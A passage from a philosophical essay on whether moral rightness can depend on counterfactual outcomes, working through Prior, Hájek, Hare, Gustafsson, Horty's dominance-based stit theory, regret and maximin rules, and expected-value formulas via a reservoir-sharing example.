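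Similarity can't solve Adams's original problem either. Plantinga had adopted the theory as an account of counterfactuals in general, so Adams applied it to Keilah. Saul didn't besiege Keilah in the actual world, so the world most like ours in which David stays might be one where Saul leaves him alone and Israel's later history goes on much as before. We wouldn't conclude from this that Saul would have left him alone. We have to count only the relevant similarities, such as those in causal laws and people's characters, and Adams had already argued that these don't settle what a free person would do.

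Whether claims about what someone would freely have chosen are false or indeterminate affects Moore's rule. Suppose the city waits and the town shares, for a value of 6. If building might have produced 10 and might have produced 2, then it is false that it *would* have produced more than 6. In *Ethics*, Moore says that an action is right whenever no alternative would have produced more, so waiting was right. But in the chapter on free will he requires a right action's results to be at least as good as what would have followed from any alternative. It isn't true that 6 is at least as good as what would have followed from building, so by this version waiting was not right. Moore treated these as two ways of stating one rule, but they are equivalent only if each action has a single outcome.

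If the statements are indeterminate, it is also indeterminate whether waiting was right. But some verdicts are still determinate. For example, if the city builds and the town shares, building was right on every acceptable choice of the most similar world, because waiting could have produced at most 6.

### Hájek's trip to the pub

The reservoir table allows some definite verdicts because it has only four possible results. Hájek argues that real actions are not like this. In his example, you can either help an old lady across the street or go to the pub, and you help her. To apply Moore's rule, we need to know how history would have gone if you had gone to the pub.

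If history had gone differently, someone would have tossed a coin that was never actually tossed. Hájek finds it laughable to claim that the first such coin would have landed heads, or that it would have landed tails. The same goes for the claim that ticket number 17 would have won the next lottery. Conception also depends on chance, since a slight delay can change which sperm fertilises which egg, and so which child is born. A different child would have met different people and perhaps had children, and each of these events would have led to more chance events.

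In Hájek's picture, the effects of our actions grow with time rather than fade, as Moore had hoped. Among the histories that might have followed your trip to the pub, some contain a series of saints and geniuses, and others a series of tyrants. So even if we leave the exact history unspecified, there is no moderate range within which its value would have fallen. If claims about what would have happened are indeterminate, then so is almost every moral comparison, including the one between giving to Oxfam and going on a killing spree. Hájek regards this conclusion as absurd.

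The results are no better if the claims are false. Any alternative action might have led to a better history or a worse one. Moore's first wording permits the killing spree, because it is never true that an alternative would have turned out better. His later wording forbids even the gift to Oxfam, because it is never true that the gift turned out at least as well as the alternatives would have.

The difficulty arises even if we ignore the distant future. Suppose a psychopath is considering connecting a doomsday device that will go off if a fair coin lands heads. It isn't true that billions of people would die if he did this, because the coin might land tails. A theory that considers only what *would* happen therefore can't explain what is so wrong with connecting the device. A consequentialist could answer that billions of people would certainly be at risk, and that this is bad in itself.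 Hájek replies that being at risk is much less bad than dying, so this answer still leaves out the worst thing about the action. He would replace claims about what would happen with probabilities.

### Why determinism may not help

This might seem a reason to hope that determinism is true. If the laws of nature and the state of the world fix how the council will vote, it seems there must be a fact about how it would vote after either of the city's possible actions. The council would not be free in Prior's sense, but the city would at least have outcomes to compare under Moore's rule.

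Hájek thinks this is still too optimistic. The laws produce a definite future only from a complete and exact starting state, and "you go to the pub" doesn't describe one. You might have entered at 6:03 pm, 24 seconds and 17 milliseconds, or a millisecond later. Small differences grow, so the earlier arrival might eventually have led to the saints and the later one to the tyrants. Determinism gives each exact arrival its own future, but it doesn't settle which exact arrival would have happened. The action you actually perform doesn't have this problem, because you perform it in one exact way.

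We could try to compare more precise actions, such as entering the pub at exactly 17 milliseconds past the second while moving your hands in a particular way. Hájek answers that people are too clumsy for this. Even if God told you that the 17-millisecond arrival would lead to a wonderful future and the 18-millisecond arrival to a terrible one, you couldn't use the information, because nobody can control their movements so finely. By Moore's own definition, an action is available only if you could have done it if you had chosen to. You could have chosen to arrive at that exact millisecond, but you would have succeeded only by luck.

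So consequentialists face a dilemma. The actions people can choose between don't have single outcomes, and people can't choose between actions described finely enough to have them. Hájek thinks no level of detail in between avoids both problems. You can perhaps choose to arrive within a given second, but not within a given tenth of a second, and even arrivals within the same tenth of a second could lead to very different futures.

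Even perfect control over your own movements would not fix the future, because you are only a small part of the world. The philosopher Hilary Greaves has claimed that, if determinism is true, a sufficiently precise description of an act fixes the whole future that would follow. Hájek replies that the future also depends on what everyone and everything else is doing at that moment, which even a perfectly precise description of your own movements doesn't include.

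### Holding the rest of the world fixed

A natural reply is that when we imagine you going to the pub, we keep the rest of the world as it actually was, except where your action would have changed it. Suppose someone offers you a bet on heads, you decline, and the coin lands heads. Most people would say that you would have won, because they assume the coin would have landed the same way if you had bet. Holding things fixed in this way doesn't have to rest on a loose intuition. *Counterfactuals and historical possibility* (Placek and Müller, 2007) gives exact truth conditions for historical counterfactuals, including ones about lost bets, without using the vague notion of similarity.

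Hájek has two answers to the reply, which holds fixed whatever doesn't depend causally on your action. First, any movement slightly disturbs the surrounding electromagnetic field, and the disturbance spreads at the speed of light, so much more depends on your action than we normally assume. Second, if determinism is true, you could not have gone to the pub unless either the laws of nature or the entire past had been different. Lewis suggests a small miracle shortly before your choice, while the philosopher Cian Dorr suggests a slightly different past all the way back to the Big Bang. Hájek argues that many different small miracles, or many slightly different pasts, would have brought you to the pub, and that their consequences would have differed.

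His point about the electromagnetic field seems too strong as an account of how we ordinarily reason. If any physical influence were enough to stop us holding an outcome fixed, we could not say that you would have won the bet, since your accepting it would also have disturbed the field around the coin. But we have much less reason to hold the town's vote fixed than the coin toss, because the council will know whether the city has built the reservoir and will vote partly in response. When other people react to what an agent does, we can't assume that their choices would have been the same if the agent had acted differently.

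Hájek raises another difficulty, which applies even to modest claims about the near future. Most philosophers think the truth of a counterfactual depends on context, including what the speakers have in mind and how precise they are trying to be. If rightness depends on counterfactuals, then whether you did the right thing could also depend on who is discussing it and what they find salient. Hájek doubts that moral judgments vary in this way.

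### When the facts depend on your own choice

When the planners say "if we build, the town will share" while deciding what to do, they assume that the statement's truth doesn't depend on whether they build. Adams calls such statements deliberative conditionals. He notices that similarity accounts put this assumption in doubt, because they make the statement's truth depend on which worlds are most similar to the actual one, and which world is actual depends partly on what the planners decide. If a strict causal law connects building with sharing, the assumption holds, because the statement is true whichever action they choose. Without such a law, its truth may depend on the decision it was supposed to guide.

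Hare (2011), in *Obligation and Regret When There is No Fact of the Matter*, imagines a wheel of fortune with alternating red and black sectors. You can decline to spin it and receive $20. If you spin, you get $100 for red and nothing for black. The exact force of your spin determines the result. If you decline, there is no fact about which colour you would have got, because "if you had spun the wheel" doesn't specify the force.

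Now suppose you are going to spin the wheel and get black. An omniscient being who cared about you would want you to decline and take the $20. But Hare thinks that you have most reason to spin. It is true that you will get black if you spin, but this would not be true if you declined. In his view, a fact can be a reason for an action only if it would still be a fact if you performed that action. So he distinguishes what the omniscient being would want you to do from what you have most reason to do, although both are objective senses of "ought".

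Hare's principle is too broad as it stands. The fact that someone needs help is a reason to help them, even though they will no longer need it once you have helped. Hare could answer that the person did need help beforehand, whereas if you decline to spin, there was never any truth about the colour. He would then have to explain why this difference matters. If he can, his principle has a surprising consequence for the city. Suppose the city is going to build and the town is going to refuse, which gives a result of 2. Anyone who knew this would want the city to wait. But if it did wait, there would be no fact that the town would have refused, so the coming refusal would not give the city a reason to wait.

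Gustafsson (2019), in *Is Objective Act Consequentialism Satisfiable?*, finds a related problem even if each action does have a single outcome. Suppose you are choosing between becoming an investment banker and becoming a voluntary worker. You will become a banker because you are selfish, and you will do little good with your money. If you had become a voluntary worker, it would have been because you were more altruistic, and you would have done more good. But an altruistic person would have done even more good as a banker, by giving the money away. Gustafsson represents this with three possible worlds:

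| World | Choice | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The actual world | Banker | 1 |
| The closest world to the actual one where you volunteer | Volunteer | 2 |
| The closest world to *that* one where you are a banker | Banker | 3 |

You actually become a banker, which is wrong because volunteering would have produced 2 instead of 1. But if you had volunteered, that would also have been wrong, because becoming a banker would then have produced 3 instead of 2. Since either choice would be wrong, Gustafsson concludes that one cannot always satisfy objective act consequentialism, which is Moore's rule with any value in place of pleasure. You will make the later decisions about your money yourself, but when you choose a career you can no more control them than the city can control the town's vote.

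The argument assumes that there is a unique closest world for each action, though Gustafsson thinks he could restate the example with probabilities if there isn't. It also assumes that the same actions are available whichever one you choose, and that if you had acted differently, something about the situation beforehand, such as your desires, would have been slightly different. He draws this last assumption from soft determinism, the view that determinism is true but people are sometimes able to act otherwise.

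One could try to block the argument by saying that in the closest world where you volunteer, you have exactly the same selfish desires until a tiny miracle changes your choice. The closest world to that one where you become a banker would then be the actual world, with a value of 1, and volunteering would be right. Gustafsson objects that you would then be choosing against your own judgment and desires, which is a strange way to assess what volunteering would be like. This is a good reply if your desires determine your choice, but it is less convincing if you were undecided and could really have gone either way, as Prior thought people could. However, anyone who avoids Gustafsson's problem by appealing to open choices has to allow that other people's choices may be open too, which makes it doubtful that each action has a unique outcome.

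Describing the actions more finely doesn't help either. We could distinguish becoming a selfish banker from becoming an altruistic banker, and say that only the altruistic banker acts rightly. But someone who is actually selfish can't choose to become an altruistic banker. Gustafsson also considers requiring only that some action would be right in the situation you actually face. Volunteering passes this test, since it is better than being a selfish banker. But if you volunteered, you would be a more altruistic person in a different situation, where volunteering would be wrong.

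## Can actions be ranked without a single outcome for each?

If nothing settles what the town would do, Moore's rule has no outcomes to compare, but the planners might still have good reasons for choosing. For example, if every history in which they build is better than every history in which they wait, they should build. John Horty developed a theory along these lines in his book *Agency and Deontic Logic* (2001), whose title refers to the logic of obligation and permission, and revised it in *Perspectival Act Utilitarianism* (2011).

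Horty accepts Prior's picture of time. Paul McNamara explains in a review of *Agency and Deontic Logic* that in Horty's framework, statements about open choices are neither true nor false at a moment, and that his theory of what agents ought to do doesn't rely on expected value. Horty's theory is therefore a form of consequentialism that someone who agrees with Prior can consider.

### Choosing a set of histories

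Horty starts with the tree of moments and gives each history a numerical value. He then divides the histories that run through a moment into separate sets, one for each action open to an agent. To act is to select one of these sets. He took this model of action from Nuel Belnap, Michael Perloff and Ming Xu. Logicians call it "stit", short for "sees to it that".

The Build/Share and Build/Refuse histories, for example, belong to the same set, and the city cannot now choose one over the other. No agent alone can select a single history while other people's choices or chance events could still affect which one occurs.

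In this framework, an agent sees to it that something happens only if it happens in every history in the selected set. So the city can see to it that there is a reservoir, but not that the reservoir is full. McNamara thinks this is too strict. Suppose a gunman shoots someone, and a gust of wind could have blown the bullet off course but didn't. By this definition, the gunman didn't see to it that the victim was hit, because his choice didn't guarantee it. McNamara says this "smacks of getting away with murder".

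The framework also requires that when several agents choose at the same moment, every combination of their choices is possible. *The Varieties of Ought-Implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* (2026) calls this principle, the independence of agents, pivotal. If the city and town councils vote at the same moment, neither council's vote can prevent the other from voting as it likes.

### Comparing actions state by state

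Horty gives a counterexample to the proposal that agents ought to do whatever they do in the best possible history. You can keep $5 or stake it on a coin toss, which leaves you with $10 if you win and nothing if you lose. In the best history you gamble and win, so the proposal implies that you ought to gamble, however poor the odds. It likewise implies that the city ought to build, because in the best history the city builds and the town shares.

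Paul Bartha (2002), in another review of *Agency and Deontic Logic*, finds the counterexample convincing but points out that it assumes only your money matters. If the bookmaker's money counts equally, every outcome is equally good. He suggests replacing the gamble with research that might lead to cheap energy or to a nuclear disaster.

An agent could also consider how likely each outcome is. According to McNamara, Horty avoids this because he believes such probabilities are often unavailable or meaningless, especially when the outcomes involve people's choices. Decision theorists distinguish between risk, where the probabilities are known, and uncertainty, where they are not, and Horty's theory is meant for uncertainty. Horty acknowledges that the distinction is controversial. Many followers of Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage assume that probabilities can always represent an agent's assessment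 of what might happen, so uncertainty reduces to risk. Others, including Daniel Ellsberg, have disagreed.

Horty relies on dominance instead. The states that he considers are the possible combinations of choices that all the other agents make at the same moment. *A Neutral Temporal Deontic STIT Logic* (2019) gives the reason: an agent cannot influence these choices, so it can treat them as a state of nature, like the weather. Horty then compares two actions, A and B, as follows:

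1. Take one state, and consider only the histories in which the other agents make those choices.
2. A is at least as good as B in that state if every remaining history in which the agent does A is at least as valuable as every remaining history in which it does B.
3. A dominates B if A is at least as good as B in every state, and B is not at least as good as A in every state.
4. An action is optimal if no available alternative dominates it.

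An agent with finitely many actions ought to bring something about exactly when every optimal action guarantees it. Suppose another person secretly decides how the coin lands at the moment you decide whether to gamble. Neither gambling nor declining dominates the other, so you have no obligation to gamble and none to decline.

It matters that Horty compares actions one state at a time. Suppose the city and the town vote at the same moment, and a cheaper design raises the value of a half-empty reservoir from 2 to 5:

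| | Town chooses Share | Town chooses Refuse |
|---|---|---|
| City chooses Build | 10 | 5 |
| City chooses Wait | 6 | 4 |

Building is better than waiting whether the town shares or refuses, so Build dominates Wait. Horty quotes Savage, who called this kind of reasoning "unquestionably appropriate" under uncertainty. We could not rank the two actions if we compared all the histories at once, because building might produce 5 and waiting might produce 6.

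### Two definitions of a right action

With the original numbers, where a half-empty reservoir is worth only 2, neither action dominates the other, and a theory that counts every optimal action as right allows the city to do either. But if the city builds and the town, voting at the same time, refuses, then building was wrong in an obvious sense, since waiting would have produced 4 instead of 2.

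Horty captures this judgment with a second definition, which he calls orthodox. An action is right on this definition if it is best given what the other agents actually do. In *Two kinds of agent-relativity*, Humberstone similarly recommends treating spilt milk as fixed, and he extends this to milk that other people will freely spill, provided we can't influence them. Horty also quotes J. H. Sobel's remark that one can't work out what act utilitarianism requires without assumptions about what other agents will and would do.

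The two definitions can conflict even when one action dominates the other. In a case of Horty's, two agents choose at the same moment. The first has a safe action and a risky one, and the second can either help or not:

| | Second agent helps | Second agent does not help |
|---|---|---|
| First agent plays safe | 1 | 1 |
| First agent takes the risk | 1 | 0 |

The safe action dominates the risky one, so taking the risk is wrong by the first definition. If the first agent takes the risk and the second agent helps, the result is 1. Playing safe would have produced no more, so taking the risk was right by the orthodox definition. Both verdicts are plausible, because the agent gambled for no possible gain but also did as well as it could have.

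In his book, Horty developed the two definitions as separate theories. In *Perspectival Act Utilitarianism* (2011), he combines them by making rightness relative to the moment from which we assess the action. For a given moment, we consider only the choices by other agents that are compatible with the histories running through it. The action is right relative to that moment if no alternative dominates it across those choices.

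At or before the time of the action, the second agent still might or might not help, so both columns count and taking the risk is wrong. At any later moment in a history where the second agent helped, only the first column counts, so taking the risk was right. Horty's combined theory therefore agrees with dominance before the choice and with the orthodox definition after it.

The philosopher John MacFarlane came to a similar view about truth in 2002. He holds that the truth of a statement about the future depends both on the context in which someone makes it and on what he calls a context of assessment. A forecast that was neither true nor false in March may count as true when we assess it in May. Horty's proposal also goes beyond the dated moral judgments that Smith recommends, because it lets us judge an act from a later date.

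This is a good account of why we judge the same action differently before and after we see how it turned out. But an agent has to decide before seeing the outcome, so the theory is no more help in choosing than dominance was.

Another complication arises if the other agent has already chosen but has hidden the result, like the council whose vote is in a locked drawer. *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2019) discusses Horty's examples of this kind. Someone places a coin on a table and covers it. You can bet on heads or tails, winning €10 if you are right and nothing if you are wrong, or decline and receive €5. The winning bet is the best action whichever way up the coin is, so you know that you ought to gamble but not which bet to make. If declining pays €10 instead, it seems clear that you should decline, yet the theory counts the winning bet as equally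 good.

Ramírez Abarca and Broersen deal with this by distinguishing what an agent objectively ought to do from what it subjectively ought to do. For the subjective "ought", they compare actions across all the situations the agent can't tell apart. When declining pays €10, it dominates both bets, so the agent subjectively ought to decline. When it pays €5, no action dominates any other, and the agent has no subjective obligation to gamble.

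### When the other agent can respond

In the original story, the town votes after the city has acted, which is harder for Horty's theory because the town may respond to what the city does. Horty acknowledges in his book that his states leave out the influence of natural events and of other agents' later choices, and he treats the omission as a first approximation.

We can't repair the theory by adding the later choices to the list of states. In Horty's tree, the states at a moment have to divide the histories at that moment. If the city builds, the histories in which the town later shares don't separate from those in which it refuses until the town votes. The town also has two possible votes, one after Build and one after Wait, on different branches, so "the town shares" is not a single state that the city might already be in.

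Assuming that the town will vote the same way whatever the city does can lead to bad decisions. Suppose the reservoir is more expensive, so that waiting is worth 12 if the town shares and 4 if it refuses, while building is still worth 10 or 2. Waiting is better by 2 whichever way the town votes, so it seems to dominate building. But if the town would share only if the city built, building would produce 10 and waiting would produce 4.

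Later choices cause trouble for the orthodox definition too. If the city votes to wait and the town votes to share at the same moment, the town cannot be reacting to the city's vote, so we can reasonably suppose that it would still have shared if the city had built. But if the town votes afterwards, it may be responding to the city's decision to wait, so even in hindsight we may not have the comparison that the orthodox definition needs.

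### Response patterns as states

What the city can't change is the way the town would respond to each of its actions. We can therefore use the town's four response patterns as states, with the same values as before:

| | Always Share | Always Refuse | Share only after Build | Share only after Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build | 10 | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| Wait | 6 | 4 | 4 | 6 |

Build is better under the first and third patterns, and Wait is better under the second and fourth, so neither dominates. When the two councils vote at the same time, only the first two patterns matter, because the town cannot respond to the city's choice. The number of patterns grows quickly with the number of actions. If the city had ten actions, and the town could share or refuse after each, there would be 2¹⁰, or 1,024, patterns.

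Someone who believes in basic facts about free choices can read this table in the same way as the hidden coin. Prior would deny that any of the patterns is true of the town, but he could still use the table as a list of every way to pair a possible result of building with a possible result of waiting. If one action has the better result in every pair, he can rank it higher even though no pair is the true one.

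Including every pattern makes dominance much harder to achieve. The cheaper reservoir is worth 5 if the town refuses, and Build dominated Wait when the councils voted together. If the town votes later, it might share only if the city waits, and then building would produce 5 and waiting would produce 6. With every pattern included, Build dominates Wait only if the worst result of building is at least as good as the best result of waiting. This is the crude comparison of all histories at once that Horty's comparison of separate states was supposed to improve on.

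Sometimes the planners can do better by ruling out a pattern. If they could be sure that the town would not refuse to share after Build but share after Wait, the cheaper reservoir would again dominate. It would win by 10 to 6, 5 to 4 or 10 to 4, and the planners would not need to know which of the remaining patterns was true. Adams might allow this if building could not make the town less willing to share, by the reasoning he applied to the mayor's bribe. Prior could not easily agree, because if the town might refuse after Build and might share after Wait, nothing in his tree rules out the combination.

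There are also cases where the planners don't have to rule out anything. Suppose the city's wells are failing, so that waiting is worth only 1 whatever the town does:

| | Always Share | Always Refuse | Share only after Build | Share only after Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build | 10 | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| Wait | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Building now dominates waiting. The planners can't say whether building would produce 10 or 2, and there may be no fact about which, but either would be better than the 1 from waiting. Stalnaker's supervaluations support the same verdict, since building is better on every acceptable choice of the most similar world. So Prior's argument, if sound, shows that an agent can't rank actions by first finding one total for each, but it doesn't rule out ranking them by their consequences in other ways.

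### Why dominance seldom applies

The example works because the table leaves out everything that happens after the town's vote. Once we include later choices and chance events, the value of "Build and Share" varies from one history to another. McNamara notices the odd result that an action whose histories differ in value within a state is not even at least as good as itself, because Horty requires every history of one action to be at least as good as every history of the other.

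If we take the whole future into account, dominance might never rank any two actions. If Hájek is right that saints or tyrants could follow almost anything a person does, a gift to Oxfam doesn't dominate a killing spree. Under Horty's theory, an action is right when no alternative dominates it, so the killing spree could be permissible. We can avoid this result only by leaving out the remote future or by assuming that it would be equally good whatever the agent does.

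McNamara's main objection to Horty's theory applies even when we consider only the near future. Suppose you are obliged to keep an appointment and can get there only by car. At any junction on the way, another driver could choose to run a red light and kill you. In that case you would have been better off at home, so driving doesn't dominate staying at home, and Horty's theory implies that you have no obligation to keep the appointment. Many ordinary obligations would disappear in the same way. McNamara accepts that Horty may be right about what is reasonable when we have no idea what other people will do. But he thinks we usually rely on something more than dominance, or something different, even without numerical probabilities.

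The problem matters in practice because *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) uses Horty's theory to state the obligations of self-driving cars. In its definition, one action dominates another only if it is preferable whatever the other agents do. Unless the designers' model restricts what other road users can do, a car might have very few obligations, since almost any manoeuvre could turn out badly if another driver were reckless enough.

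### Worst cases and regrets

Decision theorists have proposed stronger rules that still don't use probabilities. One, called maximin, is to choose the action whose worst possible result is best. With the original numbers, the worst result is 2 for building and 4 for waiting, so the city should wait.

Another rule considers regret, the difference between what an action produces under a given pattern and what the best available action would have produced under the same pattern. The city should choose the action whose largest possible regret is smallest:

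| Regret | Always Share | Always Refuse | Share only after Build | Share only after Wait | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Wait | 4 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

Building could leave the city worse off than waiting by at most 4, while waiting could leave it worse off than building by 6. So the city should build under the regret rule and wait under the worst-case rule, although both rules are applied to the same information.

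The worst-case rule is easier to reconcile with Prior's view because it needs only the lowest value among the histories in which the city performs each action, not a fact about what the town would have done otherwise. But because it ignores every result except the worst, the city should still wait under this rule even if a shared reservoir were worth a million instead of 10.

Comparing actions by their worst results can also fail to recommend an action that dominates. Suppose a gamble pays $10 for heads and $5 for tails, and you receive $5 if you decline. You can't lose by gambling and might gain, but the worst result is $5 either way, so the rule treats the two actions as equal. The best repair is to apply dominance first, and to compare worst results only when neither action dominates the other. Even then, the rule doesn't help with total consequences, because the worst results may be equally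 bad if every action might be followed by centuries of tyranny.

The regret rule takes good results into account as well, but it has a different weakness. Suppose the city could also drill into an aquifer. Drilling is worth 9 if the town leaves the aquifer alone and 0 if the town later pumps it dry. Building now has a possible regret of 7, because it might produce 2 when drilling would have produced 9. The largest regret from waiting is still 6, and the largest from drilling is 10. Under the rule, the city should now wait, although it should have built when drilling wasn't an option. It is hard to see why an option that the city rejects should change its choice between the other two.

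With only two actions and every response pattern included, the regret rule in effect compares the sum of each action's best and worst results, at least when neither action dominates. The sum is 12 for building and 10 for waiting. This gives the same ranking as treating the best and worst results as equally likely, which is a strange assumption to make about the town if we avoided probabilities because we have none.

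### Adding a little probability

Bartha observes that Horty's framework can't represent probabilities. One modest extension treats a coin toss at the moment of choice as though another agent were choosing between heads and tails. This lets us use dominance when chance, rather than a person, determines the state. But if you toss the coin only when you accept a gamble, there is no toss when you decline, so heads and tails can't serve as states. The town's later vote caused the same difficulty.

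If an action has no single outcome, we can attach the chances to the action itself. Suppose that if you accept a gamble, you have an even chance of winning. A win is worth at least 9 and a loss at least 2, with the exact values depending on what other people do afterwards. The gamble has no single expected value, but it can't be worth less on average than (9 + 2) ÷ 2, or 5.5. If declining is worth exactly 5, you should accept. We can make this comparison without a single outcome for accepting, but we need definite chances of winning and losing and a limit on how badly things could go afterwards.

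*A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* (2021) adds agents' beliefs to the framework. In the reservoir example, the planners would need one probability that the town shares after they build and another that it shares after they wait. Horty doubted that other people's choices usually have well-understood chances, as coin tosses do.

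## Does expected value solve the problem?

Most decision theorists would advise the planners to compare the expected values of building and waiting instead of looking for the single outcome of building. If each possible result of the town's vote has a probability, these expected values exist even while the vote is open.

### Two formulas

One way to calculate expected value uses the probability of each response given the city's action. Call it the conditional formula:

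EV(a) = Σ P(r | a) × v(a, r)

Here r is a response by the town, P(r | a) is its probability given that the city does a, and v(a, r) is the value of the resulting history. Suppose the town shares with probability 0.5 after either action:

- Build: (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × 2) = 6
- Wait: (0.5 × 6) + (0.5 × 4) = 5

So the city should build. But perhaps the town's councillors would resent a reservoir that nobody had consulted them about, so that they share with probability 0.3 after Build and 0.7 after Wait:

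- Build: (0.3 × 10) + (0.7 × 2) = 4.4
- Wait: (0.7 × 6) + (0.3 × 4) = 5.4

Now the city should wait, although the value of each history is the same as before.

The other way to calculate expected value gives probabilities to the town's response patterns. Call this the pattern formula:

EV(a) = Σ P(k) × v(a, k(a))

Here k is a response pattern, and k(a) is what the town does after action a under that pattern. Suppose the planners give probability 0.2 to Always Share, 0.2 to Always Refuse, 0.1 to Share only after Build, and 0.5 to Share only after Wait. The probabilities of the patterns in which the town shares after Build add up to 0.3, and those of the patterns in which it shares after Wait add up to 0.7. Build therefore scores 4.4 and Wait scores 5.4, as before.

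Many other assignments give the same result. The planners could put 0.3 on Always Share, 0.3 on Always Refuse, 0.4 on Share only after Wait and 0 on the remaining pattern, and the totals would still be 0.3 and 0.7. So they don't need an opinion about how the town's response to one action relates to its response to the other. Dominance and regret, by contrast, depended on which combinations of responses were possible, and those combinations are what Prior would find hardest to accept.

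The two formulas agree whenever the city's action is not evidence about the town's response pattern, that is, when P(k | a) = P(k) for every pattern k and action a. If the city builds, the town shares exactly when its pattern is Always Share or Share only after Build. P(Share | Build) is therefore the probability of those two patterns given that the city builds. If conditioning on building doesn't change the patterns' probabilities, both formulas use the same weights.

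### When the city's choice is evidence about the town

In the earlier example, the town pays for a connecting pipe in January only if it expects the city to build in March, and it shares only if the pipe is in place. By March, the only patterns left are Always Share and Always Refuse. Suppose the reservoir is the expensive one, so building is worth 10 or 2 and waiting 12 or 4. Suppose also that the town's forecasts are right nine times out of ten, whichever action the city takes.

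The conditional formula gives Build a score of (0.9 × 10) + (0.1 × 2) = 9.2 and Wait a score of (0.1 × 12) + (0.9 × 4) = 4.8. The pattern formula reverses this ranking. If q is the planners' probability that the pipe is already there, Build scores 2 + 8q and Wait scores 4 + 8q, so Wait scores 2 more for any value of q.

Evidential decision theorists rank actions by the conditional formula, and causal decision theorists use something like the pattern formula. This example has the structure of Newcomb's problem, the standard case on which they disagree. The causal theorist argues that the pipe either exists or doesn't, and that nothing the city does in March can change that. The evidential theorist points out that cities that build in these circumstances do much better on average than cities that wait. The causal theorist replies that the builders did better because of what the town expected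 of them in January, and that each of them would have gained another 2 by waiting.

A consequentialist has some reason to side with the causal theorist, because building in March doesn't bring about a pipe in January. But the pattern formula seems to require a probability that some pattern is true of the town, and Prior denies that any pattern is true of it while its choice is open. The philosopher Brian Skyrms avoids this difficulty in his version of causal decision theory. He replaces the patterns with background conditions that the agent can't affect, each of which fixes only the chances of the possible outcomes.

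For example, suppose that waiting is again worth 6 or 4, and that the town council is equally likely to be friendly or hostile. A friendly council has a 0.8 chance of sharing after Build and 0.6 after Wait. For a hostile council, the chances are 0.2 and 0.4. If the council is friendly, Build scores 8.4 and Wait scores 5.2. If it is hostile, they score 3.6 and 4.8. Averaging over the two kinds of council gives 6 for Build and 5 for Wait. The planners have accounted for what they can't influence without assuming any fact about how the council would vote.

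### Chances or credences

The probabilities in these formulas could be chances or credences. Hájek prefers to repair objective consequentialism with chances. In his reformulation, an action's value is the average value of its possible consequences, weighted by their chances at the time of choice, conditional on the action. An action that nobody performs has no consequences, but its possible consequences still have chances conditional on it, and these chances are features of the actual world. So if the city waits, a historian can ask what the chance of Share given Build was on the morning of the decision, and she doesn't need to know how the town would have voted.

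In *Decision-Theoretic Consequentialism and the Nearest and Dearest Objection* (1991), the philosopher Frank Jackson defended the version that uses credences. Mason quotes his best-known example in full in *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness*. Jill, a physician, can give her patient John one of three drugs for a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve the complaint without completely curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill him, but Jill can't tell which is which.

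Jackson's argument doesn't need numbers, but they make its structure clear. Suppose a complete cure is worth 10, relief is worth 8 and death is worth −1,000. Drug A then has an expected value of about 8, while B and C each have an expected value of (10 − 1,000) ÷ 2 = −495. Jill should clearly give drug A. But she knows that either B or C would cure John, so drug A doesn't have the best consequences of the three. By Moore's rule, she is therefore certain to act wrongly if she gives it.

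Using chances doesn't help Jill. John's body and the chemistry of the drugs presumably already determine which drug will kill him, so the chance that drug B is fatal is close to 1 or close to 0. If B is the cure, the chance version recommends B, just as Moore's rule does. The editor's summary at PhilPapers gives another example. A die lies under a cup with the six facing up, and you can pay $6 for a bet that pays $12 if it shows a six. Objective consequentialism implies that you should pay. You can't see the die, so the bet is worth only $2 on your evidence, and subjective consequentialism implies that you should decline.

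Chances therefore address Prior's problem, in which the outcome isn't yet settled, and credences address Jackson's, in which the outcome is settled but the agent doesn't know what it is. Planners usually face both problems at once. Hájek connects chances and credences with a simplified form of Lewis's Principal Principle, C(A | ch(A) = x) = x. If a rational agent knows that the chance of A is x, her credence in A is also x. If she doesn't know the chance, her credence is the average of its possible values, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Planners who think the chance of sharing is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8 should therefore have a credence of 0.5.

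The principle doesn't remove every disagreement between the versions. In the pipe case, the chance that the pipe exists in March is already 1 or 0 and doesn't depend on whether the city builds or waits, so conditional chances favour waiting. But Hájek also states the subjective version with conditional credences, and these favour building, because the planners would take their own decision as evidence of what the town had expected. Anyone who adopts the subjective version also has to choose between evidential and causal decision theory.

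### What the doomsday coin adds

The clearest example of what we gain by using probabilities is Hájek's psychopath, who might connect a doomsday device to a fair coin. If the device can kill eight billion people, connecting it kills four billion in expectation, and leaving it alone kills none.

Probabilities also let us distinguish between better and worse versions of the same act. If the device has a one in ten chance of going off, the expected number of deaths is 800 million, and if the chance is nine in ten, it is 7.2 billion. It isn't true in either case that billions of people *would* die, so we can't distinguish the two devices if we consider only what would happen. We can also explain why the psychopath acted wrongly even if the coin lands tails and nobody is hurt. The possible deaths count in proportion to their probability, so we don't have to claim that exposure to a risk is itself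 a great harm.

### Whether free choices have chances

Suppose the psychopath gives the switch to a stranger instead of connecting it to a coin. If the stranger's choice is free and nothing settles it, there may be no probability to use in place of the coin's one half. Some philosophers who believe in free will doubt that free choices have chances.

Hájek answers that conditional chances can exist where unconditional ones don't. Even if your freely going to the pub has no defined chance, the chance that a coin lands heads given that you go is ½. This is a good answer to worries about the agent's own choice. The formula requires only chances *given* that the city builds, so the planners don't need a chance that it will build. But they need the chance that the town shares given that the city builds, and sharing is another free choice. Hájek's examples don't show that this choice has a chance,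 conditional or otherwise.

This relies on his general assumption that chances attach to every proposition that matters here. He cites Lewis and Barry Loewer, who both accept chances for a very wide range of events. He also argues from an influential view that rational credences are averages of the values that the corresponding chances might have. Nobody can average values that don't exist, yet we can have a credence in almost anything we understand. So either chances are as common as credences, or rational believers are committed to thinking that they are.

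Someone who denies that free choices have chances can reject the influential view, at least for such choices. The planners might base their credence on the council's past votes and its members' character, without supposing that they are estimating a chance. Expected value calculated from chances would then still face a problem, but expected value calculated from credences would not.

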